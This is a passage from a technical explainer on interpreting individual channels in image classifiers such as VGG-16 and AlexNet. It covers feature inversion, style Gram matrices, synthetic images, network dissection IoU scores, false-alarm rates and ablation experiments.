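| First few convolutional layers | Nearly the whole photograph | Almost nothing |
| Later convolutional layers, to conv5_3 | The object and details such as a fox's nose and eyes | Sharpness, and by conv5_2 small details of pose |
| fc6 and fc7 | Parts similar to those in the photograph | The number, position and size of the parts |
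| fc8 | Some details of the particular photograph | Most of the arrangement |

Running the search several times from different noise shows which features of an image have little effect on a layer's activations, because those features vary between the results. At conv5_2, four reconstructions of a spoonbill, a wading bird, had slightly different legs. Reconstructions of an abstract painting had the same texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places. At fc7, the spoonbill appeared several times in one image, and a monkey's eye was about 20 per cent larger than in the photograph.

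Inversion can also use only some of a layer's channels. In a version of AlexNet whose first layers keep two groups of channels separate, reconstructions from one group showed mainly colour and those from the other showed mainly edges and brightness, though no one had assigned the groups these roles.

As with perceptual loss, though, good results don't show whether single channels have meanings. Replacing the 512 channels of conv5_3 with 512 rotated mixtures of them would leave the matching term exactly the same for every image.

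Newer methods use stronger priors. Grün and colleagues describe networks that learn to produce the image directly from the activations, which is several orders of magnitude faster than a search but requires training one network per layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi warn that such networks may return an average of the possible images, which hides the variation among them. *FeatInv* (2025) feeds a layer's activations to a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and aims for realistic images with matching activations, not an exact copy of the photograph. A generator trained on photographs can add a convincing ear or wheel that the activations don't determine, which makes comparing several results even more important.

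*Readout Representation* (2025) inverts VGG-19 by adjusting a generator network called a deep image prior. It also repeats the inversion by adjusting the pixels directly, to show what the generator contributes.

### Content and style in VGG-19

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) used inversion to separate content from style in VGG-19. Each content reconstruction starts from white noise and is adjusted to minimise half the sum of squared differences between its activations and the photograph's, with no image prior. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge recovered the photograph almost perfectly from conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1. From conv4_1 and conv5_1 they recovered the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels, which agrees with the results for VGG-16.

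For style, they replaced the activations with a summary that ignores position. Let F be a table with one row per channel and one column per position in the map. The Gram matrix G has an entry for every pair of channels i and j:

G(i, j) = Σ over positions k of F(i, k) × F(j, k)

Here is a case with two channels and four positions.

```
position      1  2  3  4
channel 1     2  0  1  0
channel 2     1  0  2  3

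G(1,1) = 2×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 =  5
G(1,2) = 2×1 + 0×0 + 1×2 + 0×3 =  4
G(2,2) = 1×1 + 0×0 + 2×2 + 3×3 = 14

G =  5   4
     4  14
```

The entries 5 and 14 measure how strongly each channel responds over the whole image, and the 4 measures how much the two respond in the same places. Gatys and colleagues call the entries correlations, although the formula doesn't subtract the channels' means. Shuffling the four columns leaves the matrix unchanged, so it contains no information about where anything is. Reversing channel 2 alone, to 3, 2, 0, 1, changes the 4 to 6, because different responses now line up.

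A style reconstruction starts from noise and is adjusted to match the Gram matrices of a painting's activations, rather than the activations themselves. With conv1_1 alone, it captures only small-scale structure. As Gatys and colleagues added conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, the matched structures became larger and more complex, but the reconstructions did not recover the arrangement of the scene.

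To combine the two, they minimised

α × content loss + β × style loss

with the content taken from conv4_2 of a photograph of Tübingen and the style from five layers of a painting such as Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The ratio α/β was 1/1,000 or 1/10,000. The result showed the buildings of the photograph in the colours and brushwork of the painting.

The separation of content and style that Gatys and colleagues report in the network's representations is only partial. The Gram matrix is computed from the activations, so the activations contain the style too, and the near-perfect reconstructions from the lower layers include the brushstrokes. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that usually no image matches both the content and style targets exactly. Their experiment does show that people can still recognise a style after the spatial arrangement is discarded. The style information is spread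 over all pairs of channels, so a layer with 512 channels has a Gram matrix of 512 by 512 entries.

### Synthetic images

For a single channel, the equivalent search has no target photograph. It looks for the image x that maximises

a(x) − λ × R(x)

where a(x) is the channel's activation, R(x) penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Starting from noise, each step adds a small multiple of the gradient to the pixels, which is why the method is called gradient ascent.

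The filter from the bar example shows why the penalty is necessary. Its activation rises when the pixels in the right column get brighter and those in the left column get darker, so every step changes them in this way. The image soon shows the edge that the filter detects, but without a limit the contrast would keep growing. In deeper layers, the search also tends to fill the image with fine, noise-like patterns that activate the channel but don't resemble anything.

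*SALVE* (2025) uses a typical current method. It penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and randomly transforms the image before each step so that the result can't depend on an exact alignment of pixels. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a method called MACO, which represents the image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength and changes only its position, so the image keeps a natural balance of coarse and fine detail.

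Mahendran and Vedaldi computed synthetic images for VGG-16 and two smaller networks. The patterns became more complex with depth, more gradually in VGG-16 than in the others, and those for conv5_2 and conv5_3 were the most complex of all. Unlike Yosinski and colleagues, they deliberately showed the first few channels of each layer instead of picking ones with an obvious meaning. Some patterns suggested objects or parts, but the researchers found it hard to name them clearly and thought the meaning might lie in combinations of channels.

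Starting from different noise also helps here. For one of the few channels tested this way, four starts produced four versions of a vehicle's wheel. Together they support the label "wheel" better than a single image would, because they show which features can vary while the channel still responds. Like a set of top images, they can't show that the channel is selective.

Synthetic images can produce responses well beyond the range that photographs reach. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Their image for a brain region that responds to faces produced a predicted response about four times as high as a photograph of a face did. They describe such images as super-stimuli, not typical examples.

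### Whether networks process synthetic images like photographs

For a synthetic image to explain how a network processes photographs, the network should process both in a similar way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this on GoogLeNet in *Don't trust your eyes*, with synthetic images for the output layer, where each unit has a known class.

They picked ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each and compared them with ImageNet validation photographs that the network had classified correctly. For each layer, they computed the Spearman correlation between the activations for two images. This measures whether the activations come in the same order from lowest to highest, and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They then put the results on a scale set by the photographs:

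score = (synthetic − different) / (same − different)

Here "same", "different" and "synthetic" are average correlations. "Same" is between two photographs of the same class, "different" is between photographs of different classes, and "synthetic" is between a synthetic image and photographs of its class. If the three values were 0.30, 0.10 and 0.12, the score would be 0.1.

The score was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers. There, the activations for a synthetic image for a cat class were about as similar to those for pizza or aeroplane photographs as to those for cat photographs. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

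To test whether any unusual image would score badly, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Outside the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, so unfamiliar subjects alone do not explain the gap. The gap could also arise because photographs of the same class often share a setting as well as an object. A synthetic image without the setting would score lower even if it showed the object perfectly.

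This experiment tested only the output layer of one network, using one method of making synthetic images (the one in *Feature Visualization*), so its numbers may not hold for VGG-16 or for a channel in conv5_3. An image could also pass the test and still suggest the wrong label, for example if the channel responds to grass and its synthetic image shows a realistic cow on grass.

Geirhos and colleagues also demonstrated, on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, that someone with access to a model can make its synthetic images misleading.

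Their third result is a proof about the limits of even perfect synthetic images. Suppose the search always finds the true maximum and minimum of a channel's response, and reports both the images and the activations. Someone using this information to predict the activation for a new image can guess the midpoint between the two extremes, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The proof shows that no other way of using the information guarantees a smaller error, or even a correct answer to whether the new activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general, for trained ones and for much simpler functions.

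One case in the proof uses an image with two pixels, p and q, whose values lie between 0 and 1. One channel computes q and another computes 1 − p. Both reach their minimum of 0 at p = 1, q = 0 and their maximum of 1 at p = 0, q = 1, so a search for the images that minimize and maximize each channel could return the same pair for both. But for the image p = 1, q = 1, the first channel's activation is 1 and the second's is 0.

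The proof covers the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces such channels. People predict activations from synthetic images better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem because it shows only that success isn't guaranteed. The argument also applies to top images, since two channels can share their five or ten highest-scoring photographs and respond differently to all others. It does not apply to a plot of the whole range of activations.

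Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest what a channel might represent, not to confirm it, and always alongside images from a dataset.

### Replies and newer methods

Researchers who work on better synthetic images have conceded that people learn more from dataset images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes this partly to the synthetic images' lack of realism and partly to their use in isolation. Because synthetic images can counter confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects, it recommends using them as a supplement to dataset images.

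Realism can also conflict with accuracy. If a network relies on something odd, such as a background texture, an accurate picture of the channel may have to look unnatural, and it would score poorly on a measure of realism. A strong prior can therefore make an image easier to name by hiding what the reader needed to see.

*VITAL* (2025) tries to make the images easier to understand by aligning their distribution with that of real images and following the information relevant to the channel. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-made penalties introduce their own biases and proposes replacing them with EnergyDPS, derived from a theoretical analysis of the earlier methods. Both address how the image looks and where the search may go. A more natural image might well score higher on the path test, but it would still show only the top of the channel's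 activation range, so the limits that Geirhos and colleagues proved would still apply.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) describes features, which are learned combinations of a network's activations, using more than the images that activate them most. For each feature, a model receives a photograph with a high activation, a map of where the activation is high, a photograph with a low activation, and two reconstructions, one made after lowering the feature and one after raising it. The model must write a single sentence naming the visual property that fits all of them. To test that description, a model must use it alone to decide which of two new images activates the feature more.

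## Scoring channels against named objects and parts

With top images and synthetic images, a person has to look at a few pictures and decide what they have in common. Network dissection instead names channels by measuring how closely the places where a channel responds match the places where a named image element appears. It does this over thousands of photographs for every channel in a layer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method. In 2020, Bau and colleagues revised it and applied it to a VGG-16 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled with 365 kinds of scene.

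### How network dissection works

The 2020 version has four steps.

1. Highlight the pixels where the channel's enlarged activation maps are in their top 1 per cent across all images.
2. Run a segmentation network over the same images. This is a separate network that labels every pixel with the objects, parts, materials and colours it finds there.
3. For each image element, divide the area that the element and the highlights share by the area they cover together. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
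4. Name the channel after the element with the highest IoU, provided that this is at least 4 per cent.

Written as a formula, the score is

IoU = P(element and highlighted) / P(element or highlighted)

where P is a share of all the pixels in all the images. Because the count pools the pixels, one aeroplane that fills a photograph weighs as much as hundreds of distant ones.

Suppose an element covers 5 per cent of all pixels, a channel's highlights cover 1 per cent, and 80 per cent of the highlighted area falls on the element. Out of every 100,000 pixels, the element covers 5,000 and the highlights cover 1,000, of which 800 lie on the element. Together they cover 5,000 + 200 = 5,200 pixels, so the IoU is 800 / 5,200, or about 15 per cent.

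The example contains two other useful numbers. The precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies on the element, here 80 per cent, and it measures selectivity. The hit rate is the share of the element that the channel highlights, here 800 / 5,000 = 16 per cent, and it measures response. The IoU combines them:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / hit rate − 1

In the example, this gives 1.25 + 6.25 − 1 = 6.5, and 1 / 6.5 is again about 15 per cent. The score gives no information about whether the network uses the response, which is the third claim in "this channel represents a wheel".

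### What a score of 4 per cent allows

At an IoU of 4 per cent, the reciprocals of the precision and the hit rate add up to 26, so if the two rates are equal, each is 1/13, or 7.7 per cent. A channel can therefore be labelled "lamp" when 92 per cent of its highlighted area is not on a lamp and 92 per cent of the lamp area is not highlighted.

How hard it is to reach 4 per cent depends on how common the element is.

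| Element's share of all pixels | Highest possible IoU | Precision needed for an IoU of 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 100% | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 25% | 4% | 100% |

The highlights always cover 1 per cent of the pixels. If an element covers more than that, the highest possible IoU is 1 per cent divided by the element's share, reached when all the highlights fall on the element. This maximum is 4 per cent for an element that covers a quarter of all pixels, and lower for anything more common. If an element covers less than 0.04 per cent of the pixels, the highlights are more than 25 times its size, so the IoU again stays below 4 per cent.

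The threshold is still well above chance. If a channel's responses were unrelated to an element, the element's share of the highlighted area would equal its share of the whole dataset, and the IoU could not exceed 1 per cent. But each label is the best match from about 1,800 comparisons, so some may be luck, especially for rare elements. In the 2017 paper, as a control, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random rotations of them, which hold the same information. The number of different elements that the layer matched fell by 80 per cent.

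The highlighted share is also a choice, and the 2017 version used 0.5 per cent instead of 1. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) varied it from 0.25 to 4 per cent. The method identified fewer objects with tighter thresholds and gave more channels generic labels, such as colours and textures, with looser ones. At a loose threshold, a channel selective for paintings and another selective for horses were both labelled "brown". This happens because an element can score highest when its total area is close to the highlighted area, so highlighting more pixels favours elements that cover more of them.

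The coarse maps also limit the scores for small elements. At conv5_3, a lone activation at twice the threshold highlights about 157 pixels after interpolation, and one at ten times the threshold about 686. An eye eight pixels wide covers 64 pixels. Even if every highlight were centred on an eye, the IoU could not exceed 41 per cent in the weaker case and 9 per cent in the stronger one. A channel that responds more strongly to eyes could therefore get a lower score for them.

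### What a scene-trained VGG-16 matched

The table shows how many different elements matched at least one channel in two layers, and how many the segmentation network can label.

| | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available labels | 335 | 1,452 | 25 | 11 |
| Matched at conv5_1 | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Matched at conv5_3 | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

Conv5_3 matched more object classes than any other layer, and conv5_1 matched the most parts. The difference for parts is only three, which is too small to show that conv5_1 specialises in parts. Many of the "parts" are also not what most people would call parts, because Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right half of each object class to find channels that respond to one side of an object. If all 335 classes have these four entries, they make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts. A channel with a part label may therefore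 match the lower half of a bed rather than its headboard.

The table counts different elements because several channels often match the same one. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page for a trained AlexNet, lists 99 channels in the last convolutional layer that reach the threshold, matching 61 elements. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the scores for the same layer early in training, when 88 channels already reached the threshold but matched only 29 elements. Ten of those channels matched grass and nine matched sky. During the rest of training, the number of matching channels rose by only 11 while the number of matched elements more than doubled, so a count of channels alone would have missed most of the change.

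The segmentation network's labels contain many errors. Its average IoU is 23.4 per cent for objects, 28.8 per cent for parts and 54.2 per cent for materials. These averages give rare classes the same weight as common ones, so its labels for common classes such as beds or sky are probably much better. Errors usually lower the score of a channel that does respond to the element, but they can raise it if the channel and the segmentation network make the same mistakes. The 2017 version avoided this problem by using Broden, which combines five hand-labelled image collections and covers 1,197 image elements, but it can only score channels on photographs that somebody has labelled.

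The methods section of the 2020 paper also incorrectly lists 32 channels for VGG-16's first block, which has 64.

### The aeroplane channel

The best-known channel in the 2020 study is channel 150 of conv5_3, labelled "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0 per cent. The training data had no label for aeroplanes. Five of the scene classes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but not every photograph in them shows a plane.

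The highest possible score may not be much higher than this IoU of 9.0 per cent. The five classes make up 1.4 per cent of the validation photographs. If planes filled a fifth of each of these photographs and appeared nowhere else, they would cover 0.27 per cent of all pixels, and a perfect channel would score 27 per cent. On the same assumption, a channel with an IoU of 9.0 per cent highlights about 38 per cent of the plane area, and about 11 per cent of the area it highlights is on planes.

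The score also depends on the version of the method. The *Network Dissection* project website gives channel 151 of conv5_3, in a VGG-16 trained on the same scenes, an IoU of 15.0 per cent for aeroplanes. This is probably the same channel, numbered from one instead of zero. If so, changing the threshold and the reference labels reduced its score by two fifths without any change in the network. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

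Channel 150's highest activations also separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent, which is the average of the accuracies on planes and on other things. This is good evidence that the channel responds to planes in general and not only to the airports in the network's training set.

### Whether people accept the labels

Online workers also judged the automatic labels for channels in an AlexNet trained on scenes. For each channel, they saw 15 highlighted patches and a short phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had looked at the channel's top images, and the workers didn't know which was which. In the last convolutional layer, workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they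 accepted 37 and 82 per cent.

These rates apply only to channels for which people had found a good description, 194 of the 256 in the last layer. In that layer, workers accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for objects and for parts, but only 39 per cent of those for textures. Anyone who uses the labels without looking at the images can expect at least a quarter of the object labels to seem wrong.

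Some of the disagreement comes from the list of labels. For one channel, the automatic label was "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines". Zhou and colleagues point out that the method can't name a channel that responds to something missing from the list, such as the corner of a room. A channel that responds to the legs of wooden stools would score badly on "chair". A low score may therefore mean that the list is too short or too coarse.

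A channel's label also applies to one set of weights. When the researchers continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in the last layer kept their labels. One of the others changed from matching white dogs to matching waterfalls. Across the designs they tested, networks trained on scenes matched more elements than networks trained on ImageNet. The scene-trained VGG-16 therefore probably matches more object classes, at 51, than the standard version would.

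### How many parts have a detector

Network dissection is a method for finding a name for a given channel. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari instead started with a list of parts and looked for channels that detect each one. They used 105 hand-labelled parts, such as horse ears and bicycle wheels, from 16 kinds of object, and an AlexNet further trained to detect objects.

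Every local peak in a channel's map counted as a detection, with the activation as its score. A receptive field in the last layer covers most of an object, so for each pair of channel and part, the researchers trained a correction that turned the field into a box of the right size and position. They then searched for the combination of channels that worked best for each part. A detection was correct if its box had an IoU of at least 40 per cent with the true box.

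The researchers scored each combination by average precision, which ranks all detections from highest to lowest activation and measures how precise they remain as the list grows to include more of the true parts. The score is high only if the channels find most of the parts before they produce many false detections. They counted a part as having a detector if its average precision was above 30 per cent, which they call a generous threshold.

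By this measure, 34 of the 105 parts had a detector in the last layer. The test was favourable in other ways too, because it used images from the network's own training set and looked only inside boxes known to contain the right object. A wheel channel that also responded to trees would therefore lose little of its score. When false detections were ignored, combinations of channels located more than half of the examples for 71 parts, so most of the shortfall came from responses to other things.

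The channels detected large parts better than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and average precision. Average precision was 72.3 per cent for horse torsos and 6.6 per cent for horse ears. The channels also detected some small parts well, including bicycle wheels and people's heads. For heads, a single channel reached 58.2 per cent, and adding others didn't improve the result. For most parts, the best combination of channels was better than any single channel. Using all 256 channels at once was much worse, because the irrelevant ones added false detections.

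The researchers also ran the test on VGG-16. The table gives the average precision, in per cent, of the best combinations, averaged over all 105 parts. The columns are VGG-16's layers, and AlexNet's results are for its third, fourth and fifth convolutional layers.

| Network and training | conv3_3 | conv4_3 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet then object detection | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
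| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet then object detection | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |

VGG-16 scored slightly higher than AlexNet after training for object detection, but slightly lower with ImageNet training alone. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues don't count how many parts had a detector in VGG-16, but the similar averages suggest a number near 34. Scene training gave the lowest last-layer score for parts, although it gave more matches in network dissection. These results are compatible because most of the additional matches were objects, and a network can recognise a kitchen from its oven without distinguishing the oven's door.

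In a third measurement, an annotator judged each of the 256 channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer against each of the 16 kinds of object. The annotator looked at the ten images of the object that activated the channel most strongly, and decided whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7 per cent of the channels, or about 18, matched a part of the given object, 3 per cent matched a background such as grass, and 10 per cent matched something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. Most of the rest matched nothing the annotators could identify.

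The two annotators chose the same answer in 79 per cent of the cases that both judged, which the researchers describe as high agreement. But about 78 per cent of all answers were "no", so two people answering at random in these proportions would agree about 62 per cent of the time. The individual judgements are therefore less reliable than they appear from the 79 per cent agreement.

The 7 per cent is much lower than the 99 of 256 channels that met the threshold in the trained AlexNet above, mainly because the two studies counted different things. Network dissection counts objects, textures and colours as well as parts, and a channel needs only a small overlap with a concept over the whole dataset. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted only parts, one kind of object at a time. Their annotators also found a channel that responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws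 in images of cats, so the label "wheel" would have been misleading in general, though correct for the car images.

Judging channels by their top ten images is also more lenient than scoring them by average precision. The annotators found a matching channel for 59 of the 105 parts, compared with 34 in the automatic test. This difference would make sense if many channels respond to a part at their highest activations and to other things at slightly lower ones.

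### Hit rates and false alarms

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, ran AlexNet on ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. For each channel, they recorded how often its activation exceeded a threshold for photographs of a class (hits) and for all other photographs (false alarms).

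One of their examples comes from AlexNet's first fully connected layer, where a channel is a single number for the whole photograph. Of the 60 photographs with the highest activations for channel 1199, 59 show monarch butterflies, but a threshold that admits only those 60 catches about 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the set. For 72 monarch photographs, the activation was zero. Looking only at the top images would therefore make the channel seem a more reliable monarch detector than it is.

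A lower threshold catches more butterflies but also admits many more other photographs. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximised the hit rate minus the share of other photographs above it. For this channel the maximum was 0.82, so at most 18 per cent of the other photographs were above that threshold. Even so, about 99 per cent of the photographs above it were false alarms, because the collection has only 1,241 photographs of monarchs (0.17 per cent) and 720,000 others.

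They then examined seven conv5_3 channels of the scene-trained VGG-16 that the 2017 version of network dissection had labeled "bus". The test set contained 100,000 photographs, 100 from each ImageNet class, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses.

| Channel | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the top 100 photographs | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
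| 20 | 15% | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |
| 191 | 15% | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |
| 333 | 8% | 24 | 101.7 | 17.5 |
| 145 | 7% | 19 | 75.5 | 12.5 |
| 113 | 6% | 12 | 62.8 | 9.1 |
| 443 | 4% | 12 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| 131 | 4% | 8 | 54.0 | 5.9 |

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Even for channel 20, only 53 of the 100 photographs with the highest activations showed buses, and those 53 were 18 per cent of all the bus photographs.

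The same table can also support a more favourable conclusion. A hundred photographs picked at random would contain 0.3 buses on average, so even channel 131's top 100 contain about 27 times as many as chance would give, and channel 20's about 180 times as many. The number of buses falls steadily as the IoU falls, so the network dissection score predicts which of these channels are more selective. It did not do so for GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, where the channel with the highest IoU for "bus" had no buses among its top 100 photographs and one with a lower IoU had 58.

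The test probably exaggerates the false alarms somewhat. Each ImageNet photograph has only one category label, so a response to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light" counts as an error. Correcting this would improve the results, but probably not enough to make any of the seven channels a reliable detector.

### Why both conclusions can be right

Most of the difference between the aeroplane channel's 85.6 per cent and the poor results for buses comes from how common the object is in each test. Balanced accuracy gives plane photographs and other photographs equal weight, as if half of all photographs showed planes. In ImageNet, two of the 1,000 classes, or 0.2 per cent, are planes.

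Suppose the channel puts 85.6 per cent of plane photographs above the cut-off (its hit rate) and 85.6 per cent of other photographs below it (its correct rejection rate). If 200 of 100,000 photographs show planes, 171 of these are above the cut-off. So are 14,371 of the 99,800 others, or 14.4 per cent. Planes are about six times as common above the cut-off as in the full set, but only 171 of the 14,542 photographs there, about 1.2 per cent, show one.

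The calculation assumes that the two rates are equal, but Bau and colleagues give only their average, and the result depends heavily on the individual rates. If the rate of correct rejections were 95 per cent, the hit rate would be 76.2 per cent, and 3 per cent of the alarms would be planes. If it were 99 per cent, the hit rate would be 72.2 per cent, and 13 per cent of the alarms would be planes. For half of the alarms to be planes, the channel would have to stay below the cut-off for more than 99.8 per cent of the photographs without planes.

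A report of a channel's label should give the hit rate, the false alarm rate, the threshold and how common the element is in the images. Readers can use the two rates to work out how often a high activation would correctly indicate the element in a different set of photographs. If half the pictures from an airport showed a plane, about 86 per cent of the same channel's activations above the threshold would come from pictures of planes, assuming its rates stayed the same.

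## Testing whether the network uses what a channel seems to show

Hit rates, IoU scores and top images describe a channel's activations, but they don't show whether the network uses those activations. The usual way to test this is to set the channel's output to zero (ablation) and measure what the network can no longer do.

### How ablation works

To ablate a conv5_3 channel, a program runs the network up to that layer, replaces all 196 activations in the channel's map with zeros, and runs the remaining layers on the result. It repeats this for every photograph in a test set and compares the accuracy with that of the intact network. The weights are kept fixed because retraining would let other channels compensate for the missing one. Bau and colleagues note that researchers working on network compression have removed many channels and recovered the accuracy by retraining.

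Setting an ablated channel to a constant other than zero would give a different result. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tried both zero and the channel's average activation, and the average did more damage. Zero is the usual value of a conv5_3 activation, so an ablated map is like the map for a photograph that lacks the channel's pattern.

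To find the 20 channels that matter most for recognising ski resorts, Bau and colleagues removed each of the 512 channels in turn and ranked them by how far accuracy fell. They ranked the channels on training photographs and measured the joint effect of removing the top 20 on validation photographs, because some of the drops are due to chance. The scene collection has 100 validation photographs per class, so a channel whose removal happens to cause errors on three borderline photographs appears to lower accuracy by three percentage points. Choosing the 20 channels and measuring their joint effect on the same photographs would count these chance drops as importance, whereas they are unlikely to recur on different photographs.

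They also tested one class at a time. When every class has the same number of photographs,

overall drop = sum of the drops for each class / number of classes

If removing a channel lowered accuracy on one of the 365 classes by 36.5 points and left the others unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by 0.1 points. Bau and colleagues instead measured, for each class, the network's balanced accuracy at separating that class from all the others, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

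### The ski-resort channels

In the VGG-16 trained on scenes, network dissection had labelled the four conv5_3 channels that matter most for "ski resort" as snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, when different sets of conv5_3 channels are kept.

| Channels left in place | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
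| All but the 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50 | 0.27 |

If the intact network almost never labels another scene "ski resort", 81.4 per cent means it recognises about 63 in 100 ski resorts. On the same assumption, it recognises 28 without the four channels and 7 without the twenty. The 77.7 per cent is harder to interpret because the network gets nearly every other class wrong with only twenty channels left. It may recognise most ski resorts but also give that label to many other scenes.

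On average across all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced the accuracy for that class to 53.0 per cent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. For some classes, removing the least important channels improved accuracy. Channels that ranked among the top four for many classes tended to have higher IoU scores than those that did so for one class or none.

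This is strong evidence that the network uses these channels, but weaker evidence that their labels are right. Removing a channel labelled "snow" would hurt recognition of ski resorts just as much if the channel responded to any bright, smooth surface. Ablation measures only the damage from removing a channel, although the label fits that damage well in this example.

Bau and colleagues also looked at adversarial images, which are photographs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the network's answer. They altered a photograph of a ski resort until the network labelled it "bedroom". Activations fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree channels, and rose in the bed, head and sofa channels at places where the photograph showed none of these objects. Across 1,000 altered images, the channels that changed most were those most important to the original class and the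 false one. This confirms that the answer depends on these channels, but it also means that a "bed" channel can respond strongly to a picture in which people see no bed.

### Why selective channels can seem unimportant

Morcos and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They measured how far each channel favours a single class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (their sum)

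Morcos and colleagues scored how selective each channel was for a single class. A channel that averages 6 on one class and 2 on the rest scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. They then ablated channels one at a time and compared the damage with the selectivity. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of that effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They also found no sign that selective channels matter more in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They warned that studying highly selective units, or the images that activate them most, could be misleading.

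They measured damage by the loss over the whole test set, which averages over the classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on an AlexNet trained on scenes and looked at each class separately. Removing a channel that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops amount to 0.1 points, about half of the overall drop. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

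Across the layer, removing a more selective channel reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. Both results hold because overall accuracy is an average over classes, so it falls more when the removed channel helped many classes a little than when it helped two classes a lot.

But the largest of 365 drops is bound to be sizeable, because some class will lose a few correct classifications by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues ablated random mixtures of channels in the same layer. The largest drops were smaller for the mixtures, so single channels carry more information about particular classes than arbitrary combinations do. The researchers also used the scores from network dissection to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a channel was removed. The prediction was right for only 39 per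 cent of the channels in two networks it had not been fitted to, though this is far above chance.

Two differences limit how far the 2018 warning applies to VGG-16. First, Morcos and colleagues' convolutional networks used batch normalization, a training step that keeps each channel's activations in a standard range, and they found that it makes channels less selective. The original VGG networks don't have it. Second, as Morcos and colleagues point out, they measured selectivity for classes, not for image elements. A channel that responds only to grass, averaging 6 on five of ten classes and 0 on the others, would score only 0.38.

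Ablating one channel at a time can also make information seem unimportant when several channels carry it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, training pushes the channels to respond equally to all classes. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the average selectivity to two fifths of its original level without reducing accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of about 2 percentage points. In a larger network, it raised accuracy by more than 2 points. Pushing selectivity up lowered accuracy in every network tested, including one similar to VGG-16.

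A network can classify images well without class-selective channels. An ordinary VGG-16 may still use its selective channels, since a network trained under different pressure may solve the task differently. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some channels in a single network mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. A sensible procedure is to ablate the channel, report the damage for each class, and then ablate it together with other channels that have the same label.

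### How many channels a class depends on

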